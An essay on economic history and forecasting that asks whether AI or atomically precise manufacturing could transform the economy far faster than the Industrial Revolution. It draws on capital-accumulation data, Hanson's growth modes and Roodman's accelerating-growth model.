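# Abrupt technological transitions and the slow Industrial Revolution: what the historical precedents show

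## What is being compared, and what counts as abrupt

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from hand production to production with powered machinery. It began in Britain in the eighteenth century and took generations to spread through the economy. Writers on future technology often compare future changes to it, and since the 1980s some have argued that the next change on that scale could happen far faster.

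In *Radical Abundance*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2013) compares technological changes by how long they took. Farming spread over millennia, industry rose over centuries, and even the physical infrastructure of the internet took decades. Drexler suggests that atomically precise manufacturing, his name for factory-style production with control over the placement of atoms, might bring about a faster change than any of these. With nothing to restrain it, that change "could unfold at the speed of new digital media".

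This rests on a view of why industry grew slowly. An economy's capital stock is the machines, buildings and infrastructure it has at a given moment for producing other things. People had to build Britain's mills and engines with the labour and tools they already had, so the stock could grow only a little each year. By contrast, Drexler's factories would be able to make more factories. A company can copy a trained AI system, while a human worker takes some twenty years to grow up and learn a trade.

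Anything that helps to make more of itself tends to grow exponentially, meaning by the same percentage every year, so the yearly additions get bigger as the total does. Such growth is easiest to describe by its doubling time, which in years is about 70 divided by the yearly percentage. The AI company Anthropic has published scenarios in which an economy grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year (Bennett School of Public Policy, *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, 2026). Those economies would double in about 29 years, 13 years and just under five years.

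A bottleneck usually slows such growth, because the slowest necessary input limits the whole process however fast the other inputs grow. Vaccines were an example in a 2021 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI researchers who disagree about how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the delay is due to bureaucracy. Cutting the design time to an hour would not make the vaccine available much sooner.

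### From nanotechnology to AI

Drexler had been making the comparison since his first book, *Engines Of Creation* (1986), which proposed the assembler, a molecular machine that would build objects, including more assemblers, by positioning molecules under programmed control. He expected the technology to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, with effects "as profound as the industrial revolution, antibiotics, and nuclear weapons" combined. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in the foreword that once atom-stacking started, fifty years could bring more change than there had been since near-medieval times.

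Forty years later nobody has built an assembler, and Drexler now expects AI to make rapid progress possible. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* he grants that the chain of required developments is still long, but expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to set the pace. Among AI forecasters, Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a sequence in which AI first directs human workers, then runs autonomous replicators (machines, or networks of machines, that can build working copies of themselves), and finally reaches atomically precise manufacturing. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, object that people who expect nanotechnology within a few years of automated AI research have thought hard about how good AI might get, but not about how difficult the particular technologies are to develop.

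Mainstream economists have made the comparison too. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI might become extremely powerful within ten years and set off a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to CFi.CN's report *200经济学家集体警告* (2026).

When *Radical Abundance* came out, the economist Robin Hanson accepted in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013) that mature nanotechnology could make and remake things very quickly, but objected that this doesn't tell us how soon the technology will arrive. He guessed that it would take another one to three centuries of steady progress, which would fit Drexler's engineering just as well as a faster arrival. Drexler replied that he had described what could happen given certain technical preconditions, and had made no prediction. That is a fair reading of the book,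 but the historical comparison is still incomplete, because the figures for farming and industry describe how long real changes took from start to finish, while the figure for nanotechnology describes how fast things could change once the technology is mature.

### Four things that can be sudden

Part of the trouble is the word "sudden", which people apply to at least four different things:

- the performance of a device, such as the speed of a message across an ocean or the energy in a kilogram of explosive;
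- production, or how many units factories turn out in a year;
- adoption, or how many people and firms use the thing;
- the growth rate of the whole economy.

A jump in one measure may not show up in the others, at least not soon. For example, the real price of books in England dropped steeply after the printing press was invented, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases by a group that studies past technologies for clues about AI. Yet the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell only from 104 years to 43.

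Something similar may be happening with AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but that growth is extremely unlikely to exceed 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which they say would already be massive. The reason, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, and a long causal chain separates a better model in a laboratory from its deployment.

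Productivity figures fit this so far. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that excludes the effect of running people and machines harder. By that measure, US labour productivity rose just 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. I would not give this figure much weight, because it predates the AI progress of 2026, and someone who expects a sudden takeoff later would also have predicted little productivity growth in 2025.

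### Three clocks

Whether an advance counts as abrupt also depends on how one measures time. AI Impacts measures an advance by how many years of progress at the old rate it was worth. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken a century at the old rate but took five years, so the advance came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls this a discontinuity, and would call it "large" if the advance had come at least 100 years early.

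Whether a change counts as abrupt can depend heavily on how one models the earlier trend. AI Impacts examined the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. It counted eleven jumps of at least ten years' progress when it treated the earlier trend as linear or exponential, but none when it used a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential one.

Calendar time is a simpler measure, and it is the one that matters to people who have to react. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in 20 minutes. People would not think ten times faster, and many institutions would keep to their usual timetables. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration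 held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

A change can be smooth and still too fast in this sense. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every millimetre, but which you still wouldn't want to ski down. In the forecast it discusses, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

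Another measure is the doubling time of the new process itself. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, while today's economy takes a few decades. A head start would then be very valuable, since a country two years ahead would have four times its rival's production. Even with a short doubling time, the economy as a whole may take years to change, because the new process may start small. A sector that makes up 1% of output and doubles every year needs between six and seven years to match the size of the original economy. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, because there will be few autonomous robots and the machine tools for building more are scarce.

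Britain's industrialisation was dramatic compared with the earlier trend, but gradual in calendar time. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, puts growth in UK output per head at about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and 1.02% from 1850 to 1913, about fifteen times faster. The acceleration took nearly two centuries, so nobody lived through more than part of it. Even at the later rate, output per head took just under seventy years to double, which is about a lifetime, compared with a thousand years at the earlier rate.

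Clancy doubts that the fifteenfold figure is much of a guide to AI. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, single years with ten times the average growth were fairly common, but they are much rarer today. If we measure the acceleration against the usual year-to-year swings in growth, a repeat would raise growth in the leading economies to only about 2.8% a year. So even people who agree to judge speed by the earlier trend can draw very different precedents from the same event.

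### A definition precise enough to test

Paul Christiano, the other party to the exchange about vaccines, proposed a definition in 2018 that avoids some of this vagueness. An AI transition is gradual if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so a "gradual" transition can include growth several times faster than today's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead defines takeoffs by duration alone. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The same transition could easily be gradual by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

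Because the test is about the order of events, it can be applied to the past at any scale. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. It lists only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, when the data are very limited. The earlier case coincides with the beginning of agriculture, while the Industrial Revolution counts as gradual by this test.

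*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that a technology can improve steadily and still fail the test. If AI starts at 0.02% of an economy and grows tenfold every year while everything else grows by 3%, total output rises from 100 to 103, 108 and 129 in the first three years, then to 313 in the fourth. Output more than doubles in that fourth year without an earlier four-year doubling, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

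World output may also be the wrong thing to watch. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected it to stay on trend until the world abruptly ended, so the year of explosive growth would never come. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that humanity could pass a point of no return with AI before growth picks up. He cites European conquest as a precedent, because European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, while world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. A commenter objected that growth was already speeding up by then, since the UK's population had grown by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought. I think his general point holds even though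 the example is weaker, and that Christiano's test is best kept for questions about economic growth.

None of these measures explains why a change happened as fast as it did. To explain that, we need to know which limits on speed each historical case removed and which it left in place. Binder's automated economy, for instance, removes the shortage of workers, but it still has to wait for construction and would use up cheap oil after growing severalfold. A country that industrialised quickly by borrowing foreign designs escaped a different limit, so its record is evidence about AI or nanotechnology only to the extent that they would remove that limit too.

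## How capital grew in the British Industrial Revolution, and why it grew slowly

Britain's capital stock grew a little more than fivefold between 1760 and 1856, and its output a little less than fivefold. For capital that works out at about 1.75% a year, or a doubling roughly every forty years. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, gives the growth rates behind these totals, in per cent a year:

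| Period | Output | Capital stock | Hours worked | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.86 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 3.00 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 0.32 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

Capital's doubling time fell from a century in the first period to 23 years in the fourth, a large change that took about seventy years. According to Robert Allen's *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (2005), output per head rose by 82% over the century to 1860, or 0.6% a year. Total factor productivity is the output growth that remains after accounting for growth in labour and capital.

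### How the take-off disappeared

Economists once described a much more sudden change. W. W. Rostow argued in 1960 that self-sustaining growth starts with a "take-off", in which the investment share (the part of a year's output that goes into capital instead of consumption) rises from about 5% to 10% or more within about two decades. He dated Britain's take-off to the twenty years after 1783.

Testing this required figures for investment. Charles Feinstein produced the first systematic ones for 1760 to 1860 in *Capital Formation in Great Britain* (1978). The usual method is to estimate each year's spending on buildings, machines, ships and other assets, add it to the capital stock, and subtract whatever has reached the end of its working life. Feinstein opens the chapter by defining conjecture as "an opinion formed on slight or defective evidence or none", and warns that the sources for manufacturing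 were especially poor.

Broadberry and de Pleijt (2021), in *Capital and Economic Growth in Britain, 1270-1870*, set three versions of the domestic investment share side by side. The middle one is a 1985 calculation by Crafts. All are percentages of output:

| Estimate | 1760s | 1780s | 1790s | 1800s | 1820s | 1840s | 1850s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 8 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
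| Crafts | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | – | – |
| Broadberry and de Pleijt | 3.3 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 10.5 | 9.7 |

Crafts used Feinstein's investment figures and changed only the estimate of output he divided them by. If output grew more slowly to reach the same level in the 1820s, it must have been higher in the 1760s, so the same investment was a smaller share of it. The third row also uses new capital estimates, and it values everything at the prices of the time, whereas the other two rows use 1850s prices.

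The share does not rise from 5% to 10% in the twenty years after 1783 in any of the three rows. Broadberry and de Pleijt's row has a jump like Rostow's, from 4.9% in the 1820s to 10.5% in the 1840s, but it comes about forty years later than his and starts from a decade in which the share had dipped. They call the rise much more gradual than Rostow's, which is fair for the whole period but less so for those two decades.

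The slower output series was part of what economic historians call the Crafts-Harley view, after Crafts and Knick Harley. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had earlier converted money incomes for a few benchmark years into real output with an unsuitable price index, which greatly overstated growth in the early nineteenth century. They estimated that output grew by 2.7% a year from 1801 to 1830 and total factor productivity by 1.3%. Crafts's updated estimates are 1.62% for output and only 0.19% for total factor productivity. Estimates of capital and labour growth hardly changed, so nearly all of the reduction in estimated output growth came from lower productivity growth.

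The revision has held up fairly well. In 2015, Stephen Broadberry and several co-authors re-estimated output from the production of farms, industry and services, and found slightly slower growth still in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. However, Crafts accepts that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than historians had assumed, so output per industrial worker must have grown faster than the work of the 1980s implied. This leaves the estimates of national growth mostly unchanged, and *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) still describes a gradual acceleration.

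### Where the growth came from

Growth accounting splits output growth into the parts due to more capital, more labour and higher productivity:

*growth of output = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity*

The shares are those of profits and wages in national income, on the assumption that each input earns roughly what it adds. For 1800–1830 Crafts uses 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour. Capital growth of 1.59% then contributes 0.64 percentage points and labour growth of 1.33% contributes 0.80. Output grew by 1.62%, which leaves about 0.19 for productivity. Every error in the other figures ends up in this remainder. (One entry for 1830–1856 must be slightly off, for instance, because the inputs in that row imply 0.56 and the published figure is 0.46.)

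So in those thirty years most of the growth came from more people working with more equipment, while equipment per person hardly changed. Before the railways, Britain was investing largely to keep up with its growing population. Broadberry and de Pleijt, using fixed capital other than houses, attribute only 0.08 percentage points of the yearly growth in output per head between the 1690s and the 1830s to greater capital per head. From the 1830s to the 1860s, the figure was 0.68 points, out of total growth of 1.11% a year.

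Historians have changed their views accordingly. Deirdre McCloskey wrote in 1981 that "ingenuity rather than abstention governed the industrial revolution". By abstention she meant the saving that pays for capital. Broadberry and de Pleijt would credit saving, and people working longer or more of them working, as well as ingenuity.

Estimates of productivity growth still vary a good deal. For 1800–1830, Allen gets 0.69% a year and Crafts gets 0.19%. Most of the gap arises because output per unit of labour grows more slowly in Crafts's newer data. The rest arises because Allen counts land as a third input. Farmland per worker was shrinking, so productivity had to rise to make up for it. Estimates of hours worked are also uncertain. In Hans-Joachim Voth's estimates, hours rose so much between 1760 and 1800 that output per hour would have fallen.

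Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, avoid many of these problems by using wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for early England. More workers on the same land normally means lower wages, so if population and wages rise together, something else must have made workers more productive. They estimate how strongly population pushed wages down from what happened to wages when the Black Death killed a large part of the workforce. After three centuries of plague and recovery, population and wages in 1630 were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. From then on, wages were consistently higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages would predict.

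They conclude that productivity was flat until 1600, grew by about 2% a decade until 1800, and grew by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The 5% rate is about 0.5% a year, close to Crafts's figure for 1830–1856. Broadberry and de Pleijt also find productivity growth in the seventeenth century, but in a burst of 0.67% a year between the 1640s and 1690s, which then slowed to 0.26% a year until the 1830s.

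The 5% figure depends on how one treats land. Coal reduced the economy's dependence on land because people needed less woodland for fuel and less pasture for draught animals. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before 1760 but by only 0.29% in 1860. If they hold land's importance fixed, productivity growth after 1800 is 16% a decade. The reduced dependence on land was a real gain, but whether there was a sharp break in the early nineteenth century depends partly on whether one counts that gain as productivity growth or as a change in the structure of the economy.

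### The arithmetic of a growing capital stock

Next year's capital is this year's capital, plus investment, minus whatever wears out. Dividing by the existing stock gives its growth rate:

*growth of capital = (investment share × output ÷ capital) − depreciation rate*

In Allen's model for 1860, capital received 43% of national income and earned a gross return of about 21% a year, so the capital stock must have been worth about two years' output. Investment was about 10% of output in the 1850s, which added about 5% to the stock each year. Allen finds that a depreciation rate of 2.4% a year reproduces Feinstein's estimates of the capital stock almost exactly. After depreciation, the stock therefore grew by about 2.6% a year.

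A century earlier, the investment share in Allen's data was about 6%. Capital and output grew by similar amounts over the century, so the ratio of capital to output was probably also near two at the start. Investment would have added 3% to the capital stock each year and depreciation would have removed 2.4%, for net growth of 0.6%. These results are close to the rates in Crafts's table, which are 0.70% for 1760–1780 and between 2.4% and 3% after 1830.

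In the 1760s, about four-fifths of all investment only replaced what had worn out, so a modest increase in saving could greatly speed up the growth of capital. The investment share rose by two-thirds, from 6% to 10%, but the growth rate of capital more than quadrupled.

Other definitions of capital give different ratios of capital to output. Broadberry and de Pleijt value buildings, equipment, houses, livestock and stocks of goods at £1,960 million in 1850. That is nearly four times the year's output, which *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) puts at £523 million. If capital is worth four years' output and net investment (what is left after replacing worn-out capital) is 7% of output, the capital stock grows by 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75% a year, the same as Crafts's average for 1760 to 1856, and doubles in about forty years.

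Measured depreciation also depends partly on accounting conventions. Broadberry and de Pleijt count a building at full value until the end of its assumed life, usually 80 to 100 years. In their figures, which use 1700 prices, Britain had £901 million of fixed capital in 1850, invested another £718 million over the next twenty years, and had £1,511 million in 1870. They removed only £107 million from the stock over that period, well under 1% a year.

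### Why Britain could not reinvest everything

On paper, an economy can grow faster by investing more of its output. If capital is worth four years' output, investing all output would add a quarter to the stock every year. Ignoring wear, capital would double in about three years, or in under two years if it were worth only two years' output.

But about half of national income went to workers, who needed it to live on. Their share was 53% in 1770 and 47% in 1860 in Allen's figures, and surviving household budgets suggest that on average they saved nothing. Almost all saving came from landlords and business owners, who together saved about 17% of their income. Since they received roughly half of national income, the country saved 8% or 9% of its income.

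The British rich could have saved more. Allen cites Paul David's estimate that American property owners saved 61% of their income in the nineteenth century. Rich Britons also lent the government large sums during the wars with France, and the economist Jeffrey Williamson argued that this borrowing crowded out private investment and slowed the Industrial Revolution.

Allen's simulations suggest that more saving would not have raised output much. Doubling the saving rate of property owners from 1801 onwards raises output in 1860 by 7%, from £661 million to £708 million. Extra capital soon runs into diminishing returns when the workforce stays the same size, because a second spinning machine is of little use to a mill with nobody to tend it. Robots able to do the work would loosen this limit. Doubling the rate of technical progress over the same period raises output in 1860 by 89%, since better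 techniques make each worker more productive and the resulting profits pay for the equipment.

Allen estimates that faster technical progress and a higher investment rate raised output per worker much more together than they would have separately. With neither, a growing population on limited land would have pushed it down to £28.80 a year by 1860. In his estimates, faster progress alone brings it to £33, higher investment alone to about £36, and both together to about £61. Nearly two-thirds of the gain comes from the interaction between the two, which ordinary growth accounting can't capture because it treats their contributions as separate.

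How they reinforced each other was unpleasant for workers. New techniques raised the return on capital, and the profit rate roughly doubled between 1800 and 1840. Owners saved a larger part of their income than anyone else, so a shift of income towards them raised investment. Output per worker rose by 37% in those forty years while real wages stagnated. (Bouscasse and colleagues put the stagnation down to population growth instead.)

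Allen's exact numbers deserve some caution. There was too little data to estimate the model statistically, so Allen fitted it to the division of income in 1770 and 1860. In the simulation with a low investment rate, the model becomes unreliable from 1841, when extra labour starts to reduce output, but Allen still uses the simulated figure for 1861 because it continues the earlier trend. The main point doesn't depend on these details. At the rate Britain actually saved, the shortage of better techniques held growth back more than the shortage of savings. Saving still mattered, since Allen finds that cutting the saving rate to 40% of its actual level would have cut the gain in output by about as much. The usual explanation for slow industrialisation, that people had to accumulate capital bit by bit, is therefore incomplete.

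### Machines that make machines

Adding machinery required people who could make it as well as savings to pay for it. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769 but struggled for years to build a good one at full size, partly because nobody could bore a large iron cylinder accurately enough to stop steam leaking past the piston. The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved this in about 1775 with a boring mill that supported the cutting bar at both ends, so that the bar ran straight through the cylinder instead of following the unevenness of the casting. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that a fifty-inch cylinder from Wilkinson was accurate to about the thickness of a shilling.

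The best way to cut an accurate screw was on a lathe that already had one, because the lathe had to move its tool along at an even rate. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe in which a sliding metal rest, instead of the worker's hand, held the tool, and a master screw drove it along. Such a lathe could make accurate screws for other lathes. This is about as close as the period came to machines that copy themselves, but skilled workers still had to cast, file and assemble the rest of each lathe.

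Those workers were scarce. The engineer William Fairbairn recalled that when he arrived in Manchester in 1814, people made all their machinery by hand, with only crude lathes and a few drills to help. A fitter would file each part until it matched its neighbours, so a part from one machine usually wouldn't fit another. Joseph Whitworth didn't propose a standard screw thread until 1841. An apprenticeship commonly lasted seven years. Several of the next generation's leading toolmakers, including Whitworth, Richard Roberts and James Nasmyth, had worked for Maudslay before they opened their own workshops. Parliament valued these skills enough to ban artisans from emigrating until 1824, and it restricted exports of machinery until 1843.

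This limit doesn't appear in the formula, where savings automatically become equipment. If every mill owner wants twice as many machines and the workshops can't make them, the extra money raises prices and buyers wait longer.

It is harder to say how much this slowed the economy as a whole, but the effect may have been smaller than the stories suggest, because machinery was a small part of what Britain was building. In Broadberry and de Pleijt's figures for 1850, industry had only 17% of the fixed capital, including its buildings. Houses made up 25%, farms 19%, and services, which include railways, roads and docks, 39%. Allen writes that "Manchester had to be built as well", and better lathes did little to speed up bricklaying. Even if a workshop could have copied its own tools overnight, it would still have had to wait for the town around it to be built.

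### Cotton, the exception

One industry, cotton, did grow fast even by today's standards. Britain imported about 2.5 million pounds of raw cotton in 1760, used 22 million in 1787 and used 366 million half a century later, according to David Landes's *The Unbound Prometheus* (1969). That is growth of about 8% a year in the first period, doubling roughly every nine years, and under 6% in the second, doubling roughly every twelve.

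Spinning machines greatly reduced the labour needed to spin cotton. Harold Catling, a historian of the spinning mule, estimated that a hand spinner in India needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Samuel Crompton's mule, which spun many threads at once, cut this to about 2,000 hours in 1780, and Richard Roberts's automatic version cut it to about 135 in the 1820s.

Cotton could grow this fast partly because it was small. Mill owners could hire workers from farms and cottages, and the rest of the economy fed them. Enslaved people in the Americas grew much of the raw cotton, and customers abroad bought much of the cloth. A whole economy can't draw on other domestic industries in this way, because it already includes them all. Even within cotton, the pace was uneven. Mechanised spinning produced far more yarn than before, but hand-loom weavers still wove most of it until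 power looms spread in the 1820s and 1830s.

A sector's contribution to national growth is its growth rate multiplied by its share of the economy. In the 1760s cotton was less than 1% of the economy, so its growth of 8% a year added less than 0.08 percentage points to the national rate. If cotton had been 5% of the economy, growth of 6% would have added 0.3 points. Falling prices also held down cotton's share, because each pound of yarn accounted for less of the nation's spending.

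Most people, meanwhile, worked in trades that had changed little. Crafts cites Harley's sector-by-sector accounts, in which productivity grew very slowly, if at all, across much of the economy, including nearly all services except transport. Kishtainy (2025) similarly explains in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that steam made little difference to national productivity before 1830 because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy.

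The capital figures follow the same pattern, though they rest partly on assumption because Broadberry and de Pleijt had to infer manufacturing investment from the growth of industrial output. Between 1750 and 1800, industry's buildings and equipment grew three and a half times over, but they accounted for only about a sixth of the increase in Britain's fixed capital because they had started at 3.5% of the total.

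## The Industrial Revolution in the long record of economic growth

British cotton grew quickly at first but, like nearly all fast-growing sectors, slowed before it made up most of the economy. If it had kept up its early pace, the whole economy would eventually have grown at cotton's rate. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a few times in history, a new way of producing things did take over the whole world economy without slowing. If that happens again in a similar way, world output could double about every two weeks.

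### Three growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of total world output since two million BC. A growth mode in this model is a long period in which the world economy grows at one roughly constant rate. In the May 2000 revision, the fit that Hanson preferred had three of them:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part | How much it multiplied world output | Value of *a* on arrival |
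|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 480 times | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 590 times so far | 0.094 |

Farming thus grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. The October 2000 revision seems to have left these figures almost unchanged, since a mailing-list summary from September 2001 gives 904 years for farming and the same numbers for hunting and industry.

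The output series has 54 points, most of them from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. Nobody measured world output before the last century or two, so DeLong (1998) inferred earlier values from population estimates. DeLong also added a fourfold rise in output per head since 1800, "somewhat arbitrarily", because about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. Spread over two centuries, this adds about 0.7% a year to growth in the industrial era.

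To join one mode to the next, Hanson combines the old economy, *x*, and the new one, *y*, with this formula:

*C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)*

If *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. If *a* is greater, the total stays close to the size of the larger economy, so growth switches quickly to the new rate once the new economy overtakes the old. If *a* is near zero, the change is very slow.

If both economies have size 1, farming's value of 2.4 gives a combined size of 1.33. This is less than their sum, as one would expect if they competed for the same land and labour, and Hanson concludes that farming mostly replaced hunting. Industry's value of 0.094 gives a combined size of about 1,600, so each economy is worth far more alongside the other. Hanson suggests that better farming freed workers for industry, while industrial techniques improved farming.

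*x* and *y* aren't actual sectors, though. In this fit, industry doesn't overtake the old economy until 2020, so the "old" part must include much of what others would call industry, as Hanson acknowledges.

### How long the transitions took

Hanson gives no lengths for the transitions, but they follow from the formula. The combined economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by *x^a* and *y^a*. When growth is 10% of the way from the old rate to the new one, the weights stand at 9 to 1 in favour of the old economy. At 90% they stand at 9 to 1 in favour of the new. The ratio between them must therefore rise 81-fold, and it grows at *a* times the difference between the two growth rates:

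*length of transition = ln(81) ÷ (a × difference in growth rates)*

The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39. Farming grew at 0.076% a year and hunting at almost nothing, so the move to farming took 4.39 ÷ (2.4 × 0.00076), or roughly 2,400 years. Industry's full growth rate is about 11% a year, so the move to industry takes 4.39 ÷ (0.094 × 0.109), or roughly 430 years. Centred on 2020, that transition runs from about 1806 to 2234.

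Measured in years, industry is arriving more than five times as fast as farming did, but it is arriving far more slowly relative to its own doubling time. The transition to farming took about three of farming's doubling times, while the transition to industry needs about 68 of industry's.

By the same formula, the transition to a future mode that doubles every two weeks would take about five weeks if that mode replaced the present economy as farming replaced hunting, but about two and a half years if it blended in as industry has. Hanson's illustration assumes the slower transition. In it, growth begins to pick up noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

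The record gives little idea which to expect, because it contains only two past values of *a*, and they differ by a factor of about 25. The outcome would presumably depend on how much the new process needed the old economy. Factories that could do without existing mines, power stations and workers might displace the old economy abruptly, while factories that had to buy most of their inputs from the old economy would have to wait for it to supply them.

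Even the slow blending depends partly on the choice of model. Hanson also tried adding four exponential curves together, which uses the same number of adjustable parameters and fits nearly as well. That version replaces the single industrial mode with one that doubles every 58 years and takes over in 1730, and another that doubles every 15 years and takes over in 1903. Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret and suspected that it served only to smooth the curve. But the industrial mode in his preferred version is also odd, because it doubles every 6.3 years and the world economy has never sustained growth close to that rate.

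### One continuous acceleration

Perhaps there are no separate modes at all. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models world output since 10,000 BC with a single rule, which is roughly:

*growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks*

Here *Y* is world output, and *s*, *B* and *δ* are constants that Roodman estimates from the data. If *B* were zero, growth would be steady apart from the shocks. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so each doubling of the economy raises the first term by 46%.

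The usual explanation for accelerating growth is that ideas can be shared. Two farmers can't use the same plough at once, but they can use the same method of ploughing. If an economy doubles its workers, equipment and skills, and also doubles what it can make from a given amount of them, its output quadruples. It can then invest four times as much as before, so the next round of growth is faster.

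Taken literally, the model implies that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman interprets this as a sign that the model no longer applies at that point. In one simulation that included natural resources depletable by growth, the explosion in output turned into a collapse.

The model can also measure how unusual the Industrial Revolution was. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of them. Roodman repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, and actual output was again above the 90th percentile of the simulations.

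Three consecutive results above the 90th percentile are harder to dismiss as chance than a single result at the 95th. Roodman tested fourteen dates, and if the results were independent, the chance of such a run somewhere among them would be about 1%. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century probably did break with the past. So even the model built on continuous acceleration doesn't fully account for the Industrial Revolution, although the break looks small on a graph covering twelve thousand years.

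### What the early data can show

Ben Garfinkel thinks the early figures are too poor to support either picture. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined the population estimates behind a classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which argued that growth had long risen in proportion to population. The estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

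Agreement between different sources doesn't help much either. According to a 2023 review of the evidence, What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, four often-cited sets of population figures, including Kremer's, are essentially compiled from six others.

The data for the hunting era are worse. Hanson has only two population figures for the period before 10,000 BC: ten thousand people in two million BC and half a million in about 750,000 BC. Roodman points out that the first is based on genetic evidence about the breeding population from which modern people descend, not everyone alive at the time. The second looks like an arithmetical error, because its source assumes an inhabited area and a population density that multiply to 9.65 million people. If that figure were right, the population would have fallen by more than half by 10,000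 BC, when the usual estimate is four million, and there would be no steady hunting mode.

Garfinkel also tested whether population growth before 1700 sped up as population rose. Estimates of the exponent, which plays the same role as Roodman's *B*, ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean steady growth, and ends just below Roodman's 0.55, so the test hardly distinguishes steady growth from the acceleration Roodman found. Garfinkel gives the test little weight because the data are so bad.

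Garfinkel has other reasons for leaning towards a one-off change in how economies grow. If larger populations speed up growth by producing more ideas, it is odd that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain when China had about thirty times as many people. South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of its history, which suggests that removing an obstacle can speed up growth greatly without a change in scale. Fossil fuels also ended economies' reliance on plants for nearly all their energy.

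Paul Christiano argued the other side in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, and showed how much the result depends on them. If the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at that rate since 10,000 BC, it would have expanded 13,000-fold by AD 1. Nobody believes that, so growth must have sped up. But if the economy only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold expansion, which is quite plausible, and the evidence of acceleration disappears.

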